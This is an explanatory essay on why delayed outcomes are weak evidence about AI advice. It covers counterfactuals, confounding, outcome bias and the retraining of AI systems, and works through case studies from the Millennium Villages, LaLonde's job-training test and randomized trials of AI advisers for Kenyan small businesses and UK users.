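# Judging AI advice by what happened later: confounding, missing counterfactuals and the methods that partly repair them

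## Why a good result does not show that the advice was good

People and institutions now take recommendations from AI systems on medical treatment, business plans, job applications and bail. Advice here means a recommendation that the recipient can follow, alter or ignore. Judging advice by its result works well when the result comes within seconds, as when a programmer runs a suggested line of code. But a result that comes months or years later, such as a patient's recovery or a shop's closure, is weak evidence about the advice. Statisticians worked out most of the reasons in medical trials and studies of schooling, decades before anyone had an AI adviser.

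### Two potential outcomes, one of them visible

The usual framework goes back to *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974), and *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave it a compact general form. Each case has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result with the advice, and Y(0) is the result for the same person at the same moment without it. The effect of the advice on that case is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes happens, and no later measurement can recover the other, which is called the counterfactual. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

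*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives the example of two patients, Zeus and Hera, who each receive a new heart on January 1. Five days later, Zeus dies and Hera is alive. Suppose we learn by divine revelation that both would have been alive that day without surgery. Then the transplant killed Zeus and had no effect on Hera's five-day survival, but anyone looking only at results would count her surgery as a success.

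In daily life people get round the problem by repetition. Someone who wants to know whether a switch controls a lamp flicks it on and off. Holland points out that this assumes the lamp responds the same way every time and the first trial doesn't affect the second. Both assumptions are reasonable for lamps and most computer code, but they fail for a ten-year-old who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course, because nobody can return the child to the start of the year and teach the old course instead.

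In such cases, researchers can estimate only the average effect, which is the mean difference between outcomes with and without the advice across a population. They can use one group of people to learn about the average of Y(1) and a different group to learn about the average of Y(0). But an average can hide large differences between people. In the table that Hernán and Robins draw up for Zeus's family, 10 of the 20 members would die with a transplant and 10 would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six members and save six others, so knowing the average is little help in judging whether the advice was right for Zeus.

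### Noise

Even a perfectly fair comparison needs many cases. Suppose good advice raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, and useless advice leaves it at 50%. One client follows the advice and succeeds. That success is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely if the advice is good as if it is useless. This likelihood ratio is barely different from 1, which would be no evidence at all. Ten successes in a row raise it only to 2.6.

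Failures pull the other way. Each one multiplies the ratio by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the advice really is good, 55 cases in 100 succeed, and the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.0050 per case.

A common threshold for fairly strong evidence is 20 to 1, which means the logarithm has to reach ln(20) ≈ 3.0. That takes about 600 independent cases on average. Even with 600 cases, there is about a 12% chance that good advice would have so few successes that the record would point towards it being useless.

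The number of cases needed falls steeply as the effect grows. Detecting an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 75% would take only about 23 cases, while detecting an improvement of 2.5 percentage points would take about 2,400. These calculations also assume the evaluator already knows that the success rate without the advice is exactly 50%. An evaluator who has to estimate that rate from a comparison group needs roughly 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

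Noise is at least an honest problem. It shrinks as cases accumulate, and the evaluator can calculate how much of it remains.

### Confounding, and what random assignment does about it

A confounder is something that affects both which action people take and how things turn out. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 runners who ask an AI system for a marathon training plan, half are experienced and have a 70% chance of reaching their target time, and half are beginners with a 40% chance. The plan changes nobody's chances, but 80% of the experienced runners follow it, compared with 20% of the beginners, because experienced runners are more likely to stick to plans.

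| | Followed the plan | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced runners | 280 of 400 reach target | 70 of 100 reach target |
| Beginners | 40 of 100 reach target | 160 of 400 reach target |
| All runners | 320 of 500 (64%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |

The worthless plan appears to be worth 18 percentage points. A million runners would show the same 18 points with greater precision, which is the sense in which confounding differs from noise. Holland writes the general relation as an equation. If the advice has the same effect on everyone, then

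observed difference = average effect + [average Y(0) among followers − average Y(0) among the rest].

The bracket is the difference between how the two groups would have done without advice. For the runners it is 64% − 46%, which accounts for the whole gap. More data give a more precise estimate of the sum on the right-hand side but don't separate its two parts.

Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average. If a coin toss decides which runners receive the plan, the two groups will contain about the same number of experienced runners, and both will succeed about 55% of the time. The groups will also be similar in sleep, money, motivation and every other confounder, including those nobody thought to measure. A particular series of tosses may still put more of the experienced runners in one group, but this imbalance is noise and shrinks as the trial grows.

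Random assignment protects comparisons only between the groups it created. That protection is lost when analysts regroup people by whether they followed instructions, as a trial from the 1960s and 1970s shows. The Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and gave some of them clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, and others a placebo. After five years, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. Among the men assigned to clofibrate, however, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. Taken alone, those two figures look like strong evidence for following the doctor's advice.

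The placebo group had much the same pattern. Men who took their placebo pills faithfully had five-year survival 10.9 percentage points higher than men who did not. Inert pills cannot have caused that difference. Whatever made a man reliable about taking pills, or well enough to keep taking them, was presumably also associated with a better chance of survival. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites an earlier study which found that patients who took their medication reliably even had fewer car and workplace accidents.

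The original investigators tried in 1980 to remove the gap by adjusting for differences in the men's health, and failed. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, had more success with newer methods. They used 39 characteristics measured at the start and repeated measurements from visits every four months, so that the analysis could account for men who stopped taking pills because they were getting sicker. Their first attempt, in 2016, cut the gap to 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. A more refined version put it at 0.01 points, but its interval, from −12.2 to 13.2, was wide enough to contain the original gap, so the earlier estimate is better evidence that adjustment worked. Murray and Hernán could check both results because the right answer for a placebo was known to be about zero, but evaluators of AI advice seldom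 have a known answer to check against.

Rubin (1972), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, argued for randomizing whenever possible and treating carefully controlled non-random data as a reasonable and often necessary substitute. Most of the field still holds this position. Off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how another rule would perform, developed from this use of non-random data.

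Advice can also change the outcome people use to judge it. For example, an alarm may warn that a patient is about to deteriorate. A nurse responds, the patient recovers, and the useful alarm is recorded as false. This is called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes its own outcome through the decisions it informs. More records of the same kind would contain the same error.

### What delay adds

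A long wait between the advice and the result makes each of these problems harder. More happens in that time, so the advice accounts for a smaller share of the variation in how things turn out. If an effect of 5 percentage points after a month has faded to 2.5 points after a year, the evaluator needs four times as many cases to detect it. Confounding can also increase, because people have more time to fall ill, lose interest or drop the advice for reasons connected with how they are doing.

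Results can also take a long time to collect. If an AI adviser handles 20 cases a week and each result takes a year, advising 600 people takes 30 weeks and the last result arrives after 82 weeks. If the developer replaces the underlying model every six months, the original model advises only 520 of the 600, and the third replacement is already in use when the last result arrives. The evaluator has then judged a system that nobody uses any more. Applying that judgment to the current system requires assuming that the two give similar advice, but developers usually replace a model because the new one behaves differently.

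### Outcome bias

People do not usually discount results in the way this arithmetic implies they should. The classic experiments are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one vignette, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, and rated it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

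That experiment had only 20 participants, all students, and each saw both versions. Even so, they rated the successful decision higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failed one higher in 9%. The researchers asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias.

Another of the five experiments used gambles, which let participants see the counterfactual. A man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, and then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300, although he made the same choice and got the same $200 in both cases. Revealing the missing potential outcome therefore does not remove the bias, because people also judge the decision by the luck of the option not taken.

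Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) confirmed the main result in a much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the bypass story to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Unlike in the original study, most participants thought that they *should* take the outcome into account, and only 44 leaned toward thinking they should not. Those 44 still showed the bias, but for the majority it seems to reflect a belief about how to judge decisions more than a mistake.

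That belief is not always wrong. Baron and Hershey name two situations in which outcomes are legitimate evidence. One is a series of similar decisions, where people can learn about the odds from the results. The other is when the person judging a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew, since a bad result then makes it somewhat more likely that the decision-maker ignored a warning sign. Many users of AI advice are in the second situation because they cannot inspect the grounds of a recommendation, so they have good reason to count its results. Their error is giving too much weight to one result, which in the example above had a value of only 1.1 to 1 as evidence.

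Delegating a choice to an algorithm does not remove outcome bias. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, ran an experiment in which one person rewarded or penalized another for a risky investment. Knowing the result influenced the rewards whether the investor had made the decision or delegated it to an algorithm. People may still interpret a track record differently depending on who they believe produced it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 participants identical runs of successes and failures, and a good run raised confidence most when participants believed it came from a human forecaster.

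AI systems that learn from their own results can make a similar mistake. Some software agents write themselves a short lesson after each task and read it before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks with a choice of two tools, one of which had the better success rate over hundreds of logged runs. In the key condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model was then given both the lesson and the full log and chose a tool. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Six of the 11 models showed the effect clearly. The effect was over four times as large when the log did not state that failures were independent, so part of it may be reasonable caution. Adding an instruction to judge the decision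 only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%.

### Correcting an AI system by its results

How fast results arrive and how clearly they can be traced to particular decisions also matter for AI safety. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano isolates one part of the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers then don't have to foresee every mistake. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but continued data collection and retraining improve its behaviour before the harm adds up.

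The formal target is that, over T decisions, the system's total shortfall against a well-aligned one should be at most of the order of ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the most that a single decision can matter and k, the latency, is the number of decisions that go by before the developers can train on the latest data. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision eventually becomes small. Slow outcomes raise k. An adviser that makes 1,000 recommendations a day and learns from same-day results has a k of about 1,000. If the training has to wait a year for results, k is about 365,000, and the system needs about 133,000 times as many decisions to reach the same average shortfall.

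The argument depends on attributing results to particular outputs, as well as on getting results quickly. It assumes that training can use an unbiased estimate of how much each output was worth, which a confounded result does not provide. Christiano also assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random, which amounts to random assignment, so that the value of each possible output is well defined. He concedes that nobody can compute these values in practice, since the best decision may depend on facts that no feedback will reveal until years later. He therefore aims only for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people believe at the time, with no guarantee that it will do as well however events turn out.

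## The Millennium Villages and US job training: how aid and public policy learned to measure effects

The Millennium Villages Project was meant to show that people in the poorest parts of rural Africa could escape extreme poverty within five years. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, led it in partnership with the United Nations Development Programme and a charity, Millennium Promise. Work began in 2004 in Sauri, a cluster of villages in western Kenya, and by the end of 2006 the project had 14 sites in ten countries. Each site received its own mix of fertilizer, insecticide-treated bednets, clinics, schools, roads and water supplies. The project cost about $150 per villager a year, roughly the average villager's income.

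Similar packages had a poor record. Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference*, describe a $22 million programme that began in 1979 and covered 40,000 Kenyan households, some of them in Sauri's region. Five years after it ended, the World Bank concluded that it had no sustained impact on farmers. In southwest China, living standards had risen more in villages in a five-year project than in neighbouring villages by the time the project ended. Five years later, they had risen just as much in the average village outside the project.

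### Phones and bednets in Sauri

In June 2010 the project published results for five sites, comparing conditions at the start with those three years later. It called the changes "impacts". One of the biggest it listed for Sauri was a fourfold rise in the share of households with a mobile phone.

Michael Clemens, of the Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, and Gabriel Demombynes, of the World Bank, objected that phones were spreading across the whole of Kenya. A before-and-after comparison counts every change as an effect, so it assumes that nothing would have changed without the project. They used national household surveys to see what had happened in the surrounding countryside, and subtracted that change from the change in the villages. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

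estimated effect = (villages after − villages before) − (comparison area after − comparison area before).

For phones in Sauri, this gives (40 − 10) − (53 − 24) = 1 percentage point, or zero with unrounded figures. The table shows the same calculation for two other indicators. The surveys took place in 2003 and 2008, so the regional figures for 2005 are estimates based on an assumption of steady growth between those years.

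| Indicator | Sauri, 2005 to 2008 | Rural area of the same province, 2005 to 2008 | Before-and-after change | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a mobile phone | 10% to 40% | 24% to 53% | +30 points | 0 |
| Children under five sleeping under a treated bednet | 10% to 62% | 28% to 59% | +52 points | +21 points |
| Births with a skilled attendant | 51% to 46% | 40% to 47% | −5 points | −12 points |

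The two places can start at different levels, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the project the villages would have changed by the same amount as the comparison area. Researchers can't observe that counterfactual change. They can check whether the two places followed similar trends before the project, but that doesn't guarantee the trends would have stayed parallel afterward.

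The assumption may not have held in Sauri, because the project had picked sites with political support and community commitment, and aid groups had already worked there for 15 years. The estimate also depends on how phone ownership grew between the surveys. If it grew exponentially, about 11% of the region's rural households had a phone in 2005, and Sauri then fell about 12 points behind.

Clemens and Demombynes described their figures as better than the project's but still not rigorous. Even so, allowing for regional trends removed more than 5 points of apparent improvement from six of seven indicators in Kenya and eight of nine in Ghana, but only four of nine in Nigeria. In *The New Transparency in Development Economics*, Clemens and Demombynes (2013) reported that the estimated effect, averaged over all sites and indicators, was about half of what the project had reported.

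The project replied that the comparison was misleading because governments and charities were also distributing bednets and fertilizer outside the villages. That is a good reason not to read the estimate as the effect of bednets. But a donor deciding whether to fund the project needs to know what the project adds to the aid the villages would have received anyway, and the regional trend is a rough guide to that.

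### The child-mortality claim

In May 2012 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the project's study of nine sites. The project reported that deaths among children under five had fallen by 7.8% a year in the villages, three times the 2.6% annual decline in rural areas of the same countries.

Two days later Demombynes and Prydz, in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, pointed out two errors. The "before" figure covered the five years up to the start of the project and the "after" figure the next three. The midpoints are four years apart, but the study had divided the fall in mortality by three. Correcting this reduced the annual decline to 5.9%. The second error was that the national figure came mostly from years before the project, when mortality was falling more slowly. More recent surveys showed an average national decline of 6.4% a year, slightly faster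 than in the villages.

The project withdrew the comparison with national trends and corrected its own rate. For two years Sachs had rejected comparing the villages with national trends, but he now agreed that they should be compared over similar periods.

The corrected version of *The effect of an integrated multisector model* (Pronyk, Muniz and colleagues, 2012) kept a second comparison, with nine clusters of villages that the project had added in its third year. Researchers reconstructed earlier deaths there by asking women about their children. Deaths per 1,000 births fell from 113.3 to 88.7 in the project villages and rose from 90.3 to 96.2 in the comparison villages. After adjustment for household differences, the estimated effect was 30.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 births (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 58.5).

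That result depends on assuming that child mortality in the project villages would have risen slightly without the project, while it was falling quickly across the same countries. If the villages' rate had fallen by 6.4% a year, as the national rate did, it would have dropped from 113.3 to about 87 in four years, close to the 88.7 they reached.

Other results in the paper show how much a comparison group can change the conclusion. Measles vaccination rose from 73% to 92% in the project villages, but it was also 92% in the comparison villages. An index of household possessions rose by 19.3 points in the project villages and by 20.5 points in the others.

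### Two later evaluations

The project ended in 2015. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, evaluated ten sites by comparing them with five villages in each country, chosen after the fact. They matched villages on climate, soil, distance to cities and, for seven countries, survey data on wealth, education and health from 2006 or earlier. To avoid picking flattering comparisons, they settled on the method before collecting the final data.

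The project villages were doing significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with the largest differences in farming and health. Poverty, measured by what households consumed, did not differ significantly, although project households owned more. The project met a third of its targets. Stanford Medicine's *A look at the Millennium Villages Project* (2018) put the investment at about $600 million. It reported that Eran Bendavid, a Stanford researcher who wrote an outside commentary, saw the clearest benefits in maternal health.

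Nobody had collected data in these comparison villages before 2015, so the evaluation could compare only final levels, not changes over time. The project had looked for local leadership when it chose its sites, and matching on climate and wealth cannot remove differences in leadership. Some of the estimated benefit may therefore come from the choice of sites.

A separate site in northern Ghana had a better evaluation from the start because its main funder, the British government, required an independent evaluation with data from other villages. In *Aiming High and Falling Low*, Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya (2019) combined matching with difference-in-differences and found mostly small effects, and none on poverty, undernutrition or child mortality.

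In *Reconciling evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (2020), Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two studies are compatible because one covered ten sites over ten years and the other covered a single site for less than five. All four authors, including Sachs, had also worked on the 2018 evaluation. Their explanation is plausible, but the project's design leaves no way to separate a benefit that takes ten years to appear from an advantage that the original sites had all along. Sachs continued to defend the project. Stanford Health Policy's *The fog of development* quotes him as calling its lessons "highly pertinent" despite mixed results on poverty.

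### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found a way to check how well matching and statistical adjustment can replace random assignment. He used the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of work experience and training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former drug users and women on welfare. Administrators had assigned applicants at random, so the effect could be measured by comparing those who got the training with those who didn't. LaLonde estimated that it raised annual earnings in the late 1970s by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

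LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without a trial would have to do. He applied the standard methods of the time and checked whether they gave the right answer. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his findings and the four decades of argument that followed.

The survey members were very different from the trainees. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. In the version of the data that most later researchers use, training raised men's earnings by $1,794 in the trial. A simple comparison with the surveys makes training appear to have lowered their earnings by $8,497 or $15,204, depending on the survey.

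Adjusting for age, education, race and earlier earnings did not reliably close the gap. Many of LaLonde's estimates were still large and negative, with modest standard errors that made them look precise. They also varied widely between methods, and the usual tests of model fit gave little help in choosing among them. One method he tried, difference-in-differences, is vulnerable here because people often join a training programme after a temporary drop in earnings. Their earnings would have recovered anyway, which breaks the parallel-trends assumption.

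In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics was in the programme. They came close to the trial's result by comparing trainees only with survey members who had similar scores. However, they had restricted the data to men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left only 62% of LaLonde's trained men. When other researchers applied similar methods to LaLonde's original sample, most of the estimates were negative again.

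Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with a range of modern methods, including machine learning. Such methods work only under two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that each trainee has similar people in the comparison group. Analysts can check this and improve it by dropping people who have no match. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among people who look alike in the data, joining the programme is unrelated to how they would have done without it. Analysts cannot prove this from the same data.

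With the larger survey, every method gave a positive estimate, and several were close to the trial's $1,794. After Imbens and Xu dropped people without good matches, all the estimates were near the trial's figure for the remaining men, $1,911. With the smaller survey, the estimates initially ranged from $4 to $2,420. After the same procedure they were all negative, while the trial showed a gain of $306, but the samples were by then so small that chance could explain the difference.

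A placebo test helps show which results to trust. Imbens and Xu estimated the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The right answer is zero, as it was for the inert pills in the Coronary Drug Project. The trial's own control group gave a figure close to zero, but every method that used the surveys produced a large negative "effect", even after the matching had improved. The good results with the larger survey were therefore partly luck, and an evaluator without a trial to check against could not have known they were right.

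The methods did even worse at showing who benefited. In the trial data, estimated gains for different kinds of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the larger survey, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and training looked harmful for more than a quarter of the trainees. An adviser who used the survey estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many people for no good reason.

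Adjustment can work when the data are rich enough. Imbens and Xu cite a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings data from before each win and passed its placebo tests. Evaluators of AI advice can easily run the same kind of test. If a company's customers appear to have gained from its AI adviser in the year before they signed up, the comparison is unsound.

### Twenty years after a deworming programme

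Random assignment can make even a very late result informative. In 1998 a charity began giving deworming pills to children at 75 primary schools in western Kenya. It introduced the treatment to three groups of 25 schools in turn, so children in the first two groups received two to three more years of it than children in the third. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, traced a sample of the pupils into adulthood. Those with the extra years of treatment spent 14% more on consumption and earned 13% more per hour.

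There is no reason why events over those two decades, such as droughts, elections or the arrival of mobile phones, should have favoured one group of schools. The delay could still bias the comparison if the researchers lost touch with different kinds of people in each group. They traced about 84% of the sample.

Critics point out that the charity assigned schools from an alphabetical list instead of drawing lots, which is probably harmless but is not true randomization. They also note that the gain in consumption narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level, and that most of the benefits went to men and to people who were older when treatment began. A Cochrane review by Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2019) found that mass deworming has little or no average effect on children's weight or school performance, which makes a large effect on adult earnings harder to explain. Defenders reply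 that worms were unusually common in this part of Kenya and that many of the trials in the review took place where infections were lighter. If they are right, the result is real but may not carry over to most other places.

### Objections to trials

A programme's results may not carry over when someone else runs it, just as they may not carry over to another place. Clemens and Demombynes cite a Kenyan schooling programme that raised test scores when a charity ran it and had no discernible effect when the government did. They accept this as a serious limit on every evaluation of the Millennium Villages, including their own. But an experiment revealed the difference, so the sensible response is to test a programme in the form in which it will operate.

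Cost is a weaker objection, at least for expensive projects. Clemens and Demombynes proposed forming about 20 pairs of similar village clusters and choosing one of each pair at random to receive the package. Surveying 300 households in both clusters four times over 15 years would cost about $240,000 per pair, or 16% of the $1.5 million the project spent on each village. The project's own plan, with ten pairs and no starting data for the comparison villages, could reliably detect a fall in child mortality only if it was at least 40%.

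In 2006 Sachs said that it would be unethical to survey people intensively without helping them. Clemens and Demombynes answer that no project can reach every village, so some villages will go untreated whether or not anyone studies them. They add that spending scarce money without knowing its effect also raises ethical problems. The northern Ghana site cost about $4,500 per household, whereas supplying bednets cost about $10. Comparing either one with doing nothing cannot show which is the better use of the money. A trial in 248 Rwandan villages addressed this problem by comparing a child-nutrition programme with cash payments.

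Trials can't answer some questions. A government can't randomly assign a national economic policy within its own country, and a trial in a few villages will miss effects on prices or politics that appear only when a programme covers a whole region. Trials are also better at showing whether a package worked than which part of it did. Clemens and Demombynes concede all this, but reply that a funder choosing between projects mainly needs to know whether the package worked, while the staff running a project need quicker, repeated tests of its parts.

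### Guidance for AI tools

Aid organisations have begun to apply this division of labour to AI. In 2025 the Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder, and the Center for Global Development set out four levels of evaluation for AI tools in social programmes. Developers first check whether the model gives good answers, then whether people use the product as intended, and then whether it changes what users think and do. At the fourth level, evaluators test whether it improves outcomes such as health or income, which requires a credible counterfactual.

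Developers can often complete the first three levels in days or weeks, and repeat them whenever the model changes. Good results at those levels do not guarantee a good result at the fourth, just as a rise in bednet use does not by itself show how many deaths a project prevented. To keep a slow trial relevant while models change, an evaluator can randomize access to the whole service, including its updates. The trial then measures the effect of the service as people receive it, though not the effect of any one model. Researchers have already tested AI advice at the fourth level in Kenya, in trials with small businesses and in clinics.

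## AI advice to small businesses and to the public: trials with results months or weeks later

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 322 small-business owners in Kenya an AI business adviser and compared their takings with those of 318 owners who did not have it (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for about a year, selling food or second-hand clothes, raising poultry or running a cybercafe. Owners sent questions through WhatsApp, and OpenAI's GPT-4 replied with three to five numbered suggestions. They could send back a number to get more detail on that suggestion.

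The researchers chose at random which owners got the adviser and sent the others links to business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier studies had found that people rarely open such guides and that sending them has no effect on a business, so the guides served as a placebo. The trial needed one because owners reported their own revenue and profit, and people who have received help may want to report good news. The guides may not have fully solved this problem, since owners probably feel less goodwill about a document they haven't read than about an adviser that answers their questions.

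The study lasted just over five months. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before introducing the adviser and four times in the roughly two months afterwards. About 97% of owners completed every survey. Two months is long enough for a price cut to affect takings, but perhaps not for a new line of business to pay off.

### Results

The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much businesses differ from one another. They split the owners in half by how well their businesses were doing before the trial. The effects and intervals below come from a 2024 draft. The p-values come from the final paper's appendix and are adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

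| Group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Low performers at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| High performers at the start | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gap between high and low performers | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

The estimates changed somewhat between drafts. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports a gap of "over 0.20" standard deviations. Low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and high performers may have done over 15% better.

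The trial could not distinguish the average effect from zero, but it could have missed a small one. Judging by the interval, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if that effect was about 0.16 standard deviations or larger. The trial rules out average gains as large as the 0.4 standard deviations that some earlier trials found when AI helped people with writing and other narrow tasks.

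### What one owner could have learned

Average monthly revenue rose by 33% among owners with the adviser, from 41,134 to 54,832 Kenyan shillings, and by 26% in the control group, from 40,781 to 51,392 shillings. Many owners with the adviser would have credited it for their increase. But an owner whose revenue was growing by 26%, and who then lost 10% to bad advice, would still have seen revenue rise by 13%.

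Ordinary month-to-month changes in revenue would also have hidden the effect. The trial's published figures show how much revenue differs between businesses, but not how much one business's revenue varies from month to month. Suppose a shop's monthly revenue has a standard deviation of 30%. If the owner compares one month before the advice with one month after it, useless advice will appear to have raised revenue by 15% or more about 36% of the time. Advice that really adds 15% will be followed by a month with lower revenue just as often. To detect a 15% gain reliably, the owner would need about 63 months of records on each side, and nothing else that affects revenue could change in those ten years.

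Something besides the advice usually changes too. One milk seller in the trial wrote to the adviser because a supplier had raised prices and customers were leaving. The seller then asked what else to stock, and the adviser's suggestions included other dairy products. The seller tried yogurt, couldn't find a reliable supplier, and reported that customers didn't like it. If takings fell that month, the cause could have been the price of milk, the idea of selling yogurt or the quality of that yogurt.

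Even someone who knew exactly how the adviser affected one shop would have known little about how well it worked in general. An owner who gained 15% might have recommended it to a struggling neighbour, whom it was more likely to harm.

### An average of zero

The low-performing and high-performing halves of the sample count equally, so the average effect is (−0.09 + 0.19)/2 = 0.05. The adviser seems to have changed many owners' results, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The figure for each half is also an average, so probably some low performers gained from the adviser and some high performers lost.

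Subgroup findings need caution because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance. Otis and colleagues planned to compare owners by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Even if the adviser affected everyone equally, three independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% threshold. They found a difference only by earlier performance, and its p-value was 0.03 after they corrected for the three tests. They had registered their plan in August 2023, before most owners had answered the first survey with the adviser in place. That makes the finding much more credible than one found by searching the data afterwards.

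There is still reason to doubt this result, partly because it goes against most earlier trials, which found that AI helped the weakest workers most. The registered plan also included versions of the index on a scale similar to a logarithm, and these gave the weakest results. The researchers set them aside because that scale is very sensitive to businesses that earned nothing. This is a sound reason, but they gave it after seeing the data. The evidence is also stronger for the harm to low performers than for the benefit to high performers, which could still be zero.

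A separate analysis, in a 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues, supports the view that effects differed between owners. It used machine learning to predict which owners would gain most from the adviser. The estimated effect was 0.35 standard deviations in the half predicted to gain more and −0.27 in the other half. High performers made up a much larger share of the half that gained.

### Why the results diverged

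In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues reported that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this explanation in a later draft after further analysis of the messages. Low and high performers raised similar problems, and a model trained on the text of the questions could not predict which group an owner belonged to. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions. About a fifth of the questions concerned new business ideas, and many others were about money or farming. A coffee vendor, for example, asked how to refuse customers who wanted to pay later.

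High and low performers acted on different suggestions. In the control group, 41% of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their businesses. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the share among high performers, who were more likely to describe changes specific to their business and to mention the AI. One high performer started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. The researchers conclude that high performers were better at picking out the suggestions that suited them.

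This is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. The researchers randomized access to the adviser, not which suggestions people followed, so they can't show that discounts caused the losses. In the control group, 55% of high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the low performers who had the adviser, so discounts can't be bad for every business. High performers may also have had more money to carry out the suggestions properly.

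A further trial that randomly varied the advice could settle whether poor selection caused the losses. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests giving the AI more information about each business and warning owners about tactics that reduce their margins. If poor selection was the cause, both changes should help low performers most.

### Personal problems and hobbies

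A larger UK trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), measured separately whether people followed an AI's advice and whether it did them any good. The researchers, mainly from the government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly assigned control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

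By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies from the chatbot, 59.5% said the same. People followed personal advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

The effect on well-being was close to zero. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Immediately after the conversation, relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), and well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level.

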